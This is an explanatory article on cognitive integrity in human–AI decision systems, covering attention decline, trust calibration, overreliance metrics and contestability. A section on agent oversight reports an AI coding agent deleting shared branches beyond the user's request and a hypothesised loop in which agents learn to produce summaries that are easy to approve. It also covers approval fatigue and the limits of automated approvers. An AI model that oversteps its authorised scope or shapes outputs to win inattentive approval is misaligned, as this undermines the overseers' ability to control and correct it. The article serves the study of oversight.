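# Cognitive integrity in human–AI decision systems: attention, trust, contestability and decisions under pressure

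## What cognitive integrity means in a human–AI system

Cognitive integrity is a proposed standard for people and institutions that make decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). It concerns whether people still pay attention to what matters, trust the AI about as much as it deserves, can challenge its output, and decide soundly when time is short or the stakes are high. The term is recent, and its users disagree on what it covers. Much of the research behind it is older and is about autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls.

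Suppose an AI system in a city welfare department reads the file for each benefits claim, writes a one-page summary and drafts a decision to grant or refuse. A benefits officer approves or changes the draft, and her name goes on the letter. The system drafts one refusal on the ground that the claimant earns too much, but it has counted the wage twice because the file holds two copies of the same payslip.

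Whether the mistake reaches the claimant depends on four capacities. The first is attention, because the officer has to open the payslips even though a tidy summary gives her little reason to. The second is well-placed trust. She has to know that the system, though right on most files, has trouble with irregular paperwork, and so trust this draft less than the last one. If she finds the double count, she needs contestability, the practical ability to challenge an output, have the challenge judged on its merits and get the output changed. A "disagree" button does not provide this if nobody reads the objections. Finally, she has to be able to do all this under pressure, at ten to five with thirty files left. Her character alone is not enough, because the officer, the AI, the screen and the department's procedures form one human–AI decision system, and any of them can let the error through.

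### Three definitions

The grouping of these four capacities comes from *The First Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an April 2026 preprint by Gabriel Axel Montes. He defines cognitive integrity as a capacity, which changes over time, for "calibrated attention, trust, contestability, and decision under pressure". He calls whatever has this capacity a bounded system, which can be one person, a team, an institution or a wider public body. Montes starts from AI safety, where researchers usually ask whether a model's goals match human ones. He thinks this leaves out the judgment of the people who set those goals, read the test results and authorise the deployment. If their judgment has decayed, evidence that a model is safe is worth less.

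Montes accepts that the boundary between mind and tool can move. People have long used notebooks to think, and navigators have relied on instruments and crews. From active inference, a theory of how brains work, he borrows the Markov blanket (the set of states through which a system and its surroundings affect each other) and uses it loosely to track where a person's own remembering and deciding stop and the tool's work begins. That boundary may widen when an AI takes over part of the job, but he cares about whether a workable boundary can form again afterwards. When it cannot, he calls the result "failed reintegration". In a person, memory or judgment then operates separately from the rest of her thinking, and she no longer treats it as her own. In an institution, automated routines continue without being held to its stated purpose. Suppose the welfare department drops its AI supplier after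 three years. Old risk scores stay in the files, and a rule that someone once derived from the model still triggers home visits, though nobody left in the department can explain it. Montes calls such remains "cognitive debris". He accepts that some changes will never reverse, and in those cases he would check whether enough memory, agency, provenance and contestability survive.

Montes also lists five things an evaluator could observe. One is calibration, or how well the officer's confidence in a draft matches its chance of being right. Another is willingness to escalate uncertainty, as when she sends a doubtful file to a colleague. A third is the capacity for independent model-building, so that she can still work out for herself how the rules apply to an unusual household. A fourth is resistance to "synthetic consensus", which Montes doesn't define. Presumably he means agreement that machines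 manufacture, as when three tools trained on the same data all recommend refusal. The last is the ability to reconstruct the reasons for a consequential decision, for example when the claimant's lawyer asks for them six months later.

All this comes from a concept paper of four pages, including references, that has not been peer reviewed and contains no data. Montes gives no scale for the observables and no threshold below which integrity is lost. *Path-Sensitive AGI Alignment* (2026), a preprint posted two weeks later, uses the same definition in a mathematical framework for the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), with cognitive integrity as one of the variables. It also offers no calibrated empirical model.

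Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) use "cognitive integrity" in a narrower sense in *Position*, a paper about the understanding that human overseers need. They define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the minimum task-relevant understanding that a person in a given role must keep while working with AI for her oversight to be meaningful. An officer below this threshold still approves and refuses, but can no longer tell which she should do.

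The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, came to the term through the debate on technology and mental health. CFG's *Why we turn to AI systems* takes individual autonomy as its standard: people should exercise attention, critical thinking, decision-making and emotional regulation for themselves, and act on their own goals "rather than being steered by external systems". Influence alone does not violate this standard, since nobody develops without it. But people must be able, at least in principle, to notice the influence, weigh it against their goals and contest it, and the system must not exploit their cognitive weaknesses to bypass deliberation. CFG analyses only social media recommender systems and chatbots, so the officer's drafting tool is at the edge of its subject or just outside it.

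The same system can pass under one of these definitions and fail under another. For example, the department's officers might no longer be able to decide a claim without the draft, while a separate unit re-decides a random sample of files from the original documents and has the power to reverse errors. By Lin and colleagues' standard, the officers have fallen below the threshold, and the department should redesign their work or move the responsibility to people who can carry it. Montes lets a whole institution count as the bounded system, so the department may meet his definition even if its individual officers do not. Under CFG, this would not count as steering, but the gradual replacement of a person's own judgment by AI output is a harm in itself, which a good review unit does not remedy.

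In the reverse case, the officers know the rules thoroughly and would pass any test with the AI switched off, but the designers have pre-selected "refuse" on the approval screen because they know that tired people leave defaults alone. The officers meet Lin and colleagues' threshold. The screen is a clear violation by CFG's criteria, if one extends them to office software. Under Montes's definition, the answer depends on what happens to the decisions. Integrity has suffered if the late-afternoon refusals become less accurate or nobody can get one reversed, but not if the officers ignore the default.

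The definitions differ again on CFG's own example, a fictional fourteen-year-old called Sophie. A recommender system keeps showing her material about self-harm because she lingers on it, and a companion chatbot agrees with whatever she believes. For CFG this is a central case. The threshold does not apply to her because she oversees nothing. Montes's definition does cover individuals, though his observables suit an analyst better than a child. For decisions at work, his is the most useful broad definition and Lin and colleagues' is the easiest to test. CFG adds a concern about whose goals the system serves, which the other two mostly lack.

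### Accepting and rejecting advice

Most of the experimental evidence comes from what psychologists call the judge-advisor framework. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a "judge" who receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Here the judge is a person and the advisor is an AI. The advice is right or wrong and the person accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. The labels below follow Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, with the more common names for the two errors in brackets.

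| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding (underreliance) |
| AI advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence (overreliance) | Corrective overriding |

Overall accuracy hides these differences. Suppose the system drafts 100 decisions and 90 are right. An officer who approves them all without reading the files ends with 90 correct decisions. Her colleague, who reads the files too suspiciously, rejects eight of the ten bad drafts but also eight of the good ones, so he too ends with 90 (82 plus 8).

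Counting how often people agree with the AI is no better. If the officer would have refused the claim anyway, her agreement with a draft refusal doesn't show that she relied on it. Experimenters therefore often ask for the person's own answer, show the advice, and then ask for a second answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this sequence in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. The sequence allows a stricter count, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues and described in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which includes only cases where the person and the AI start with different answers and one of them is right. Overreliance then means giving up a correct answer for wrong advice, which is narrower than accepting any wrong advice. This method measures reliance more clearly, but it is less like real work, because few officers write down their own decision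 before the draft arrives. Also, 20 of the 22 studies used novices.

People can err by rejecting correct AI advice or by accepting wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study in which teams answered questions with AI help, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice. They abandoned a correct answer because of wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with one, but this rate rose above 10% when two AIs agreed on an incorrect answer. That is close to what Montes seems to mean by synthetic consensus, and it suggests that at least one of his observables could be measured.

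Overreliance and underreliance also differ in how much harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) discusses ASHAs, India's community health workers. An ASHA who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, but if she acts on an incorrect answer, she may give the wrong dose. This is the argument for designing against overreliance first, and it is sound where the fallback is decent. In a welfare office that habitually refuses claims, an officer who overrides an AI's correct draft decision to grant one leaves a family without money, so underreliance may be the worse error there.

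### Trust, reliance and calibration

Reliance is what a person does with advice, whereas trust is an attitude. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, did much to establish this distinction. It defines trust as, roughly, the expectation that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by it. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, which a person acts on only as far as circumstances permit. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it. An officer who distrusts the system may still approve its drafts because she has four minutes for each file, while another who trusts it completely may check every line because her supervisor audits her. Predictions based on a trust questionnaire would be wrong for both officers, and Raees and Papangelis report recent evidence that trust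 scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

Lee and See describe trust as well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the automation's capability, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so undermined the controllers' benefits.

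Trust that matches an AI's average accuracy is not enough. Suppose the drafting system is right on 98% of simple claims, which make up four fifths of the total, and on 58% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90%. An officer who gives every draft a 90% chance of being right will be slightly too doubtful of the simple claims and far too confident about the difficult ones. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and specificity, which is how far it attaches to a particular function or occasion rather than to the machine as a whole. Trust needs both to protect the claimant with the duplicate payslip, because it has to rise and fall with the AI's reliability on the case at hand.

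### Judging with the AI or through it

Two officers may reach the same decision and trust the system equally, yet the one who read the file before looking at the draft is a better check on the system than the one who read only the AI's summary. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate such cases with a counterfactual test, which asks whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgment by independent means. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own legal reasoning and knowledge of the case could have, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay could not, because the overlay is part of what she perceives. Many cases fall in between, such as Baum and Laux's example of an intensive-care clinician whose long use of a warning system has shaped her sense of which patients are in danger, so that she thinks in its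 terms even when she overrides it.

Simple arithmetic shows why this matters for oversight. If the AI gets one file in ten wrong, and an officer working from the original documents misses one error in five, then 2% of decisions go out wrong, assuming her misses are unrelated to the AI's and leaving aside any mistakes of her own. If she works from the AI's summary instead, she never sees the payslip it misread, and the figure rises towards 10%. She still approves every decision, but as Baum and Laux point out, having to click "approve" each time does not make someone an overseer if they do it without genuine judgment.

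People should sometimes judge with AI's help. The surgeon's overlay shows her things she could not otherwise see, and removing it for the sake of independence would be perverse. Someone else can provide the independent check. When the person on the front line must both run the process and oversee it, Baum and Laux recommend a structurally separate overseer who reviews patterns of decisions or compliance with the rules. This fits Montes's view that an institution can have integrity that no single member has, provided that someone in it can still look at the world directly rather than through the AI's summary.

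### What would make it a design target

Engineers can follow the instruction "preserve cognitive integrity" only once it comes with a property to measure, a design choice that changes that property, and a failure that people would recognise. Lin and colleagues provide much of this in a template: state what people must still understand, test that understanding without AI assistance, and describe what its collapse looks like. For programmers, the test might be to diagnose a planted bug unaided, and the sign of collapse is that they hand the problem back to the AI instead of debugging it. Lin and colleagues admit that the threshold is abstract and say that each field has to define its own.

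For the welfare department, the property could be the share of wrong drafts that officers catch, along with the share of correct drafts they reject. The design choice could be a screen where officers enter a provisional decision before they see the AI's. Failure would mean that officers change fewer and fewer drafts while appeal panels keep overturning the letters at the same rate as before.

Without the measurement, well-intended designs can go wrong, as an experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows. They had 240 participants judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. The extra detail did not change people's decisions when the sources conflicted, although one would expect it to make them more cautious. When the sources agreed,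 people who could see the agreement followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues had set the AI's accuracy at 75% whether the sources agreed or conflicted, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct. In many real systems it does, and following it is then more reasonable. Still, a designer who measured only how often people followed the advice would have judged this display a success.

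Cognitive integrity also has to include whether people keep their skills over time. According to *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), evaluations still focus on the immediate joint performance of person and machine, and far less on whether people stay competent. An officer can score well in such an evaluation every month while forgetting how to assess a claim.

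### Whether the term only renames old problems

For decades, human-factors researchers have had terms for much of what cognitive integrity covers. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated aid and neglect evidence against it. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. Deskilling is the loss of abilities people no longer use. A sceptic may fairly ask what the term "cognitive integrity" adds to these three.

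Lin and colleagues reply that each of the older terms describes something different from their threshold. Automation bias is behaviour at the moment of decision, while the threshold concerns a capacity. An officer may rarely defer and still be losing the ability to work out a claim, or defer often and still recover at once when something looks odd. On complacency, they argue that vigilance is not enough, because someone who notices an anomaly may still be unable to say which assumption failed. Deskilling covers the loss of manual skill in general, but the threshold requires only the understanding needed for oversight, so a programmer may forget syntax as long as she can reason about how the program fails. They say the distinctions matter because each diagnosis brings its own remedy (warnings for bias, alerts for complacency, manual practice for deskilling), and none of these is sure to preserve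 the ability to verify and reconstruct.

The conceptual point is right, but it has not been shown empirically. Lin and colleagues report no experiment that separates their threshold from the older constructs, and two of their signs of failure in healthcare, "unsafe deference" and "vigilance decay", are other names for automation bias and complacency. Settling the question would require finding people who monitor the AI well and seldom defer to it, but still fail once it is removed.

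Montes does not discuss the objection, but his broader definition may answer it better. The three older terms all describe something that goes wrong in the person, whereas contestability also depends on the procedure. An officer can be alert, skilled and properly suspicious, find the duplicate payslip, object to the refusal, and still see the letter go out unchanged because no one has the authority to reopen a draft. The older terms also do not cover underreliance, which is the rejection of correct advice. A term that covers these failures as well as the familiar ones is more than a new label, but only to the extent that someone can measure them.

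## How attention falls when the AI is usually right

A benefits officer who gets a new drafting system will probably check it closely at first. She opens the payslips in every file and finds that the drafts are nearly always right. By the third month she opens the payslips only when something in the summary looks odd, and by the sixth she reads only the summary before signing. Then the system counts a wage twice. The summary is based on the same error, so it looks normal, and nobody notices the mistake until the claimant appeals.

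When the AI has a good record, checking seems unnecessary, so the officer does less of it. She then sees less of the original evidence and is slower to notice the rare mistake. The AI's record also starts to look better than it is, because she misses more of its mistakes. If 2% of drafts are wrong, and she checks one file in four and catches 80% of the errors in those, she will notice a mistake in only 0.4% of all drafts. If she judges the AI by the mistakes she has noticed, she will put its error rate at a fifth of the true figure.

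### Fatigue, competing work and rare errors

People who monitor machines miss errors for at least three reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

In vigilance decline, people detect fewer signals the longer they watch. Researchers have mostly studied it with brief signals, which a watcher can miss in a moment of inattention. Drivers who supervise a partly automated car in a simulator, for example, spot fewer hazards as a forty-minute drive goes on. They also report high workload and stress, so monitoring is demanding work. An officer with this problem catches errors at nine in the morning that she would miss at four, and a break should help her.

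Complacency depends on what else a person has to do. The classic demonstration is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the systems for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant, at either a low or a high level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures. When monitoring the systems was the only task, though, people noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

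Some of the people who did badly had automation that was consistently poor, so a high success rate doesn't fully explain the result. Steady performance, good or bad, seems to have been enough for people to shift their attention to their manual tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not go away with simple practice. A welfare department therefore can't rely on seniority to prevent complacency, particularly if its senior officers have competing tasks such as answering the phones.

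Rare errors are hard to find even for someone who is fresh and has nothing else to do. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the account in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in a tenth of trials or fewer. Training doesn't remove the effect, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and US airport screeners among the people who show it.

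Missing rare targets differs from vigilance decline because the target does not vanish. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, and only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer. Habit may be part of the cause, with people becoming quicker to answer "nothing there" after many empty images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation for some circumstances. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and in 50% of trials among 60 people, and instead attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, missing rare targets and vigilance decline have more in common than their separate names suggest.

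Wolfe's group later tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also produced more false alarms.

These experiments all involve visual search, while an officer looking for a double-counted wage has to compare two documents and draw an inference. The percentages will not apply to her task, though the direction of the effect probably will. The participants also looked at the image, so the experiments don't measure how often errors are missed because an officer never opens the payslips.

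### Whether a better AI can make matters worse

According to Pfaff (2026), in the US Army War College commentary *From Reliability to Fit*, John Zerilli and colleagues argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. They say a system that fails more often tends to be safer because it keeps people alert.

Wolfe's figures support the point about alertness but not the conclusion. In 1,000 images, people would miss about 35 of the 500 targets at 50% prevalence and 3 of the 10 targets at 1% prevalence. At the lower prevalence, they are about four times as likely to miss each target, but they would miss far fewer in total.

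A more accurate AI leads to more wrong decisions only if the officer's catch rate falls sharply. If 2% of drafts are wrong and the officer catches 80% of the errors, 0.4% of decisions go out wrong. If the AI improves until only 0.5% of drafts are wrong, the officer would have to catch fewer than one error in five for more wrong decisions to go out than before. That is possible. The catch rate was even lower in one test of people supervising an AI agent, described below. A department may also give a reliable system more serious work, where each missed error does more harm. But it would be odd to choose a less accurate system to keep staff alert when the department could put the same effort into better checks.

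### What a check is worth

An officer who stops checking may be lazy, but she may also have done the sums. The value of a check is the chance that the output is wrong, times the chance that the check will catch the error, times the cost of missing it. Suppose 2% of drafts are wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and a missed error costs 40 minutes to put right. Then

0.02 × 0.80 × 40 minutes = 0.64 minutes, or about 38 seconds.

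A check that takes longer than this uses more time than it saves, on average. At an error rate of 0.5%, the limit falls to about 10 seconds, which is barely enough time to open a payslip. If errors also become harder to spot as they become rarer, so that the check catches only 40% of them, the limit is about 5 seconds. An officer told to "check everything carefully" will therefore probably notice that her checks take more time than they save.

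The value of a check varies from file to file. The drafting system in the earlier example was right on 98% of simple claims and 58% of difficult ones. Under the same assumptions, a check is worth 38 seconds of an officer's time on a simple claim and more than 13 minutes on a difficult one. An officer who skims the simple files and reads the difficult ones is therefore using her time well, as long as the screen shows her enough to tell which are which.

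So far the officer has borne the whole loss from an error, but in a welfare office she usually bears only part of it. Suppose a wrong refusal takes five minutes of her time, because the appeals unit does the rest, and 20 hours of the claimant's, spent on phone calls, forms and borrowing. At a 2% error rate, a check saves the officer about 5 seconds on average and the claimant about 19 minutes. If the check takes two minutes, the officer saves time by skipping it, but the claimant loses nearly ten times as much on average.

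Incentives can change how well people search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, which tested rewards, and the work on motivation and false feedback both found that the rare-target effect shrank. A department could send the results of appeals back to the officer who signed the letter and give her credit for errors she catches. Penalising only misses would be riskier, because the officer's safest response would be to reject good drafts too.

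### Approving what an AI agent does

The same problem has become acute for people who supervise AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. An agent that writes software may edit files, run commands and send data to other machines. Many agents ask their user for permission before taking these actions, and a busy agent can produce dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

The AI company Anthropic makes one such agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Almost half of command-line users had also written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions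 started with the prompts switched off.

A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are inattentive. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

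The drop from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, although Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had got through 50 prompts may simply have included a larger share of people who click quickly. About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, when they had little reason to be tired, so shorter sessions would have fixed only a small part of the failure. Developers on real projects may do better, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at risk.

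Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the design of the agents. The user has her own job to finish and must also check the safety of the system doing it. To judge one prompt properly, she has to remember the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done. The evidence is in long logs of reasoning, tool calls and messages between components. Agents produce these logs faster than anyone can read them, and some of the evidence changes or disappears. Even a simple question, such as why the agent chose one tool over another, can be impossible to answer in practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers build agents to report their processing in the agent's terms and expect users to make sense of it.

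Mitchell and colleagues' larger claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that overseers lose skill, and they also describe a potential feedback loop in training, though they don't document a case of it. Developers often use approvals as a sign that an agent has done well, but a tired user approves whatever reads smoothly. If training rewards those approvals, later versions of the agent may produce more confident summaries and simpler-looking plans, which are even easier to approve without thought.

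They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it goes, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. That difference is real, but users are plainly adapting, since so many of them have turned the prompts off. Whether this is a good adaptation depends on what they now pay attention to.

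### Lost attention or better-placed attention

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones, a turn being one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic takes the hopeful view that experienced users have changed how they supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something needs correcting.

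The figures are consistent with this reading but don't establish it. A user whose agent asks before every action has little reason to interrupt, so the change of setting would explain some of the increase even if she paid no more attention than before. Users also interrupted for mixed reasons. By Claude's own classification, they supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, which suggests that they were following the work. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can often notice from how long it is taking. The figures don't show how many harmful actions went uninterrupted.

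Interviews give a better idea of where developers put their effort. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent at work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They put their effort in beforehand, when they limited what the agent could touch, challenged its plan and split large tasks into small ones they could test, and afterwards, when they reviewed the finished code. Several adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

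Anthropic's approval data fit this pattern. Users rejected only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. Some users will have rejected a plan because they changed their minds rather than to correct a mistake, but the 39% rate indicates that users were at least reading the plans.

The weak point is between the plan and the finished code. The developers interviewed tended to assume that the agent had followed the plan and that passing tests proved the code was right. But an agent can depart from a good plan, and code can pass its tests and still be wrong. Reviewing the code afterwards is also hard. Developers found it slow to read code they had not written, and they felt obliged to re-read all of it after each fix in case the agent had changed something else.

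On this evidence, users who stop approving single steps lose little oversight, because most of them were not examining the steps anyway. They seem to have moved some of their attention to the plan, where they can catch a misunderstanding of the task. There is much less evidence that they catch an agent that understands the task but does something destructive while carrying it out. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent deletes branches from the shared server.

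Anthropic's answer is to have a second AI system approve the steps. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic published that result to justify making this "auto mode" the default in its product. The automatic approver did worse in Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, and Anthropic warned against using it in place of careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who by then may have seen very little of what led up to the question.

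### Measures and failure signatures

An organisation can tell whether people's attention has shifted elsewhere or lapsed only if it records what they look at as well as what they approve. Four measures cover most of the sequence that began with the officer's payslips.

| Measure | Failure signature | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs opened | It falls month after month, while independent review finds as many errors as before | Officers have moved their checks to riskier files |
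| Source evidence consulted | Officers open the original documents no more often for irregular or high-stakes files than for simple ones | The summary now reproduces the relevant evidence |
| Time to detection | The delay between an error and its discovery grows, and claimants or appeal panels find errors before officers do | The remaining errors are harder to find |
| Misses by position in a shift | Officers miss a larger share of errors late in the day | Harder files arrive late in the day |

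When an officer misses errors also helps to tell the three problems apart. If she misses more late in a shift, on both quiet and busy days, vigilance decline is the likely cause. If she misses errors mainly while she is also handling phone calls, complacency is more likely. Misses that follow a long run of correct drafts, even early on a quiet morning, suggest that errors have become too rare for her to expect them. A department can identify these patterns only if it knows where the errors were, so it needs either to have a sample of files reviewed a second time or to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the workflow as a test.

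Mitchell and colleagues propose similar signals for people who supervise agents. Review time may shrink while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to grow when the agent's work becomes more complicated. The reviewer may also disagree less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The researchers admit that tracking these signals is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. The signals are also easy to fake, since an officer who learns that the department counts opened payslips can open every one without reading any.

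## Measuring whether people trust AI advice at the right times

To measure whether an officer's trust is calibrated, a department has to compare what she does with good drafts and what she does with bad ones. A record that she opened the payslips doesn't show whether she was right to accept the draft. The two figures the department can get most easily are a trust score from a questionnaire and the share of drafts she accepts, but neither separates her responses to good drafts from her responses to bad ones.

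### What trust questionnaires miss

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's prediction. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the prediction. At the end, everyone rated four statements, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", on a seven-point scale.

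The highlighting seems to have made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. People who saw it switched 38.9% of the time, against 29.6% in the other group, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The two groups' trust scores were almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45, so the researchers would have concluded from the questionnaire alone that the highlighting made no difference.

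The trust scores also poorly reflected how good the advice was. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half of those each participant saw. That is no better than chance with two possible answers, yet average trust was slightly above the middle of the scale. Participants could hardly have known this, because they got no accuracy figure and no feedback after two practice reviews.

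Questionnaires give some information about how much people rely on AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report less reliance, so a low score may come from an officer who is checking properly.

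The main problem with a single trust rating is that it cannot show how trust varies from case to case, and a better-worded questionnaire would not fix this. An officer who trusts every draft equally and a colleague who trusts the simple ones but doubts the rest may both give the same rating.

Researchers still use such ratings alongside measures of behaviour. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, which they chose because each measured reliance objectively. Twenty of these also asked participants about their impressions. Nine asked about trust, five with a questionnaire about trust in automation and four with a simpler rating. The review does not include a count of how often these ratings conflicted with what people did.

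### Two people with the same agreement rate

Suppose two officers, Person A and Person B, each decide the same 100 claims with the drafting system's help. The AI's drafts are right on 80 claims and wrong on 20. Officers can only grant or refuse a claim, so an officer who rejects a wrong draft makes the right decision.

Person A accepts 76 of the right drafts and 14 of the wrong ones. She also reverses six wrong drafts, so she makes 82 correct decisions. Person B accepts 72 right drafts and 18 wrong ones, and makes 74 correct decisions. Both agree with the AI 90 times, so a manager who looked only at the agreement rate would think they were equally good at checking.

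Six of the ten drafts A rejected were wrong, compared with only two of the ten B rejected. Since 80% of all drafts were right, B would have done just as well, on average, by rejecting ten at random. He would have done better by approving everything, which would have given him 80 correct decisions.

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong drafts that a person accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of right drafts that a person rejects. A accepts 14 of 20 wrong drafts, an overreliance rate of 70%, and rejects 4 of 80 right drafts, an underreliance rate of 5%. B's rates are 90% and 10%. B accepts 90% of drafts whether they are right or wrong, so his decisions show no ability to tell good advice from bad.

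### What the person's first answer adds

These rates still don't show what the AI changed, since A may have made some of the same mistakes before she saw the drafts. To isolate the AI's effect, Schemmer and colleagues use the stricter count described earlier, limited to cases where the person and the AI start with different answers and one of them is right. They calculate two measures:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the number of times the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, divided by the number of times the person started wrong and the AI was right.
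- *Relative self-reliance* is the number of times the person kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one, divided by the number of times the person started right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose A and B wrote down the same first answers and were right on 70 claims. Their answers matched the AI's on 70 claims, and 60 of these shared answers were right. Both officers kept all their matching answers. They disagreed with the AI on the other 30 claims, and the AI was right on 20 of them. Each officer switched to the AI's answer on 20 of these 30 claims. A was right to switch 16 times, and B was right 12 times.

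The table gives their results on the common measures, with the number of studies in Raees and Papangelis's review that report each one.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct final decisions ÷ all decisions | 82% | 74% | 16 |
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the AI ÷ all decisions | 90% | 90% | 8 |
| Switching | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 67% | 67% | 8 |
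| Overreliance | Wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 70% | 90% | 13 |
| Underreliance | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 5% | 10% | 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | Right switches ÷ cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right | 80% | 60% | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept ÷ cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong | 60% | 20% | 9 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Correct final decisions after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 73% | 47% | 5 |

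B looks worse once the first answers are taken into account. He kept his own answer on ten of the disputed claims, and eight of those answers were wrong. If he had chosen the ten at random, only six or seven would have been wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues' two measures mean little separately. In their experiment, people who saw no highlighting had a relative self-reliance of 71.9%, which the researchers took as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But it also means that these people gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time, and they switched to right advice about as rarely, 29.6% of the time. They tended to keep their own answers whether the advice was right or wrong. People who saw the highlighting switched to wrong advice 30.6% of the time and to right advice 38.9% of the time, which suggests at least some ability to tell the difference.

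Researchers also calculate "overreliance" in different ways. A's rate is 70% if the denominator is all the wrong advice. It is 40% if the denominator is only the ten claims on which she started right and the AI was wrong, since she gave up four of those answers. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those four by all 30 disagreements, which gives 13%. Anyone comparing rates from two studies has to check the denominators first.

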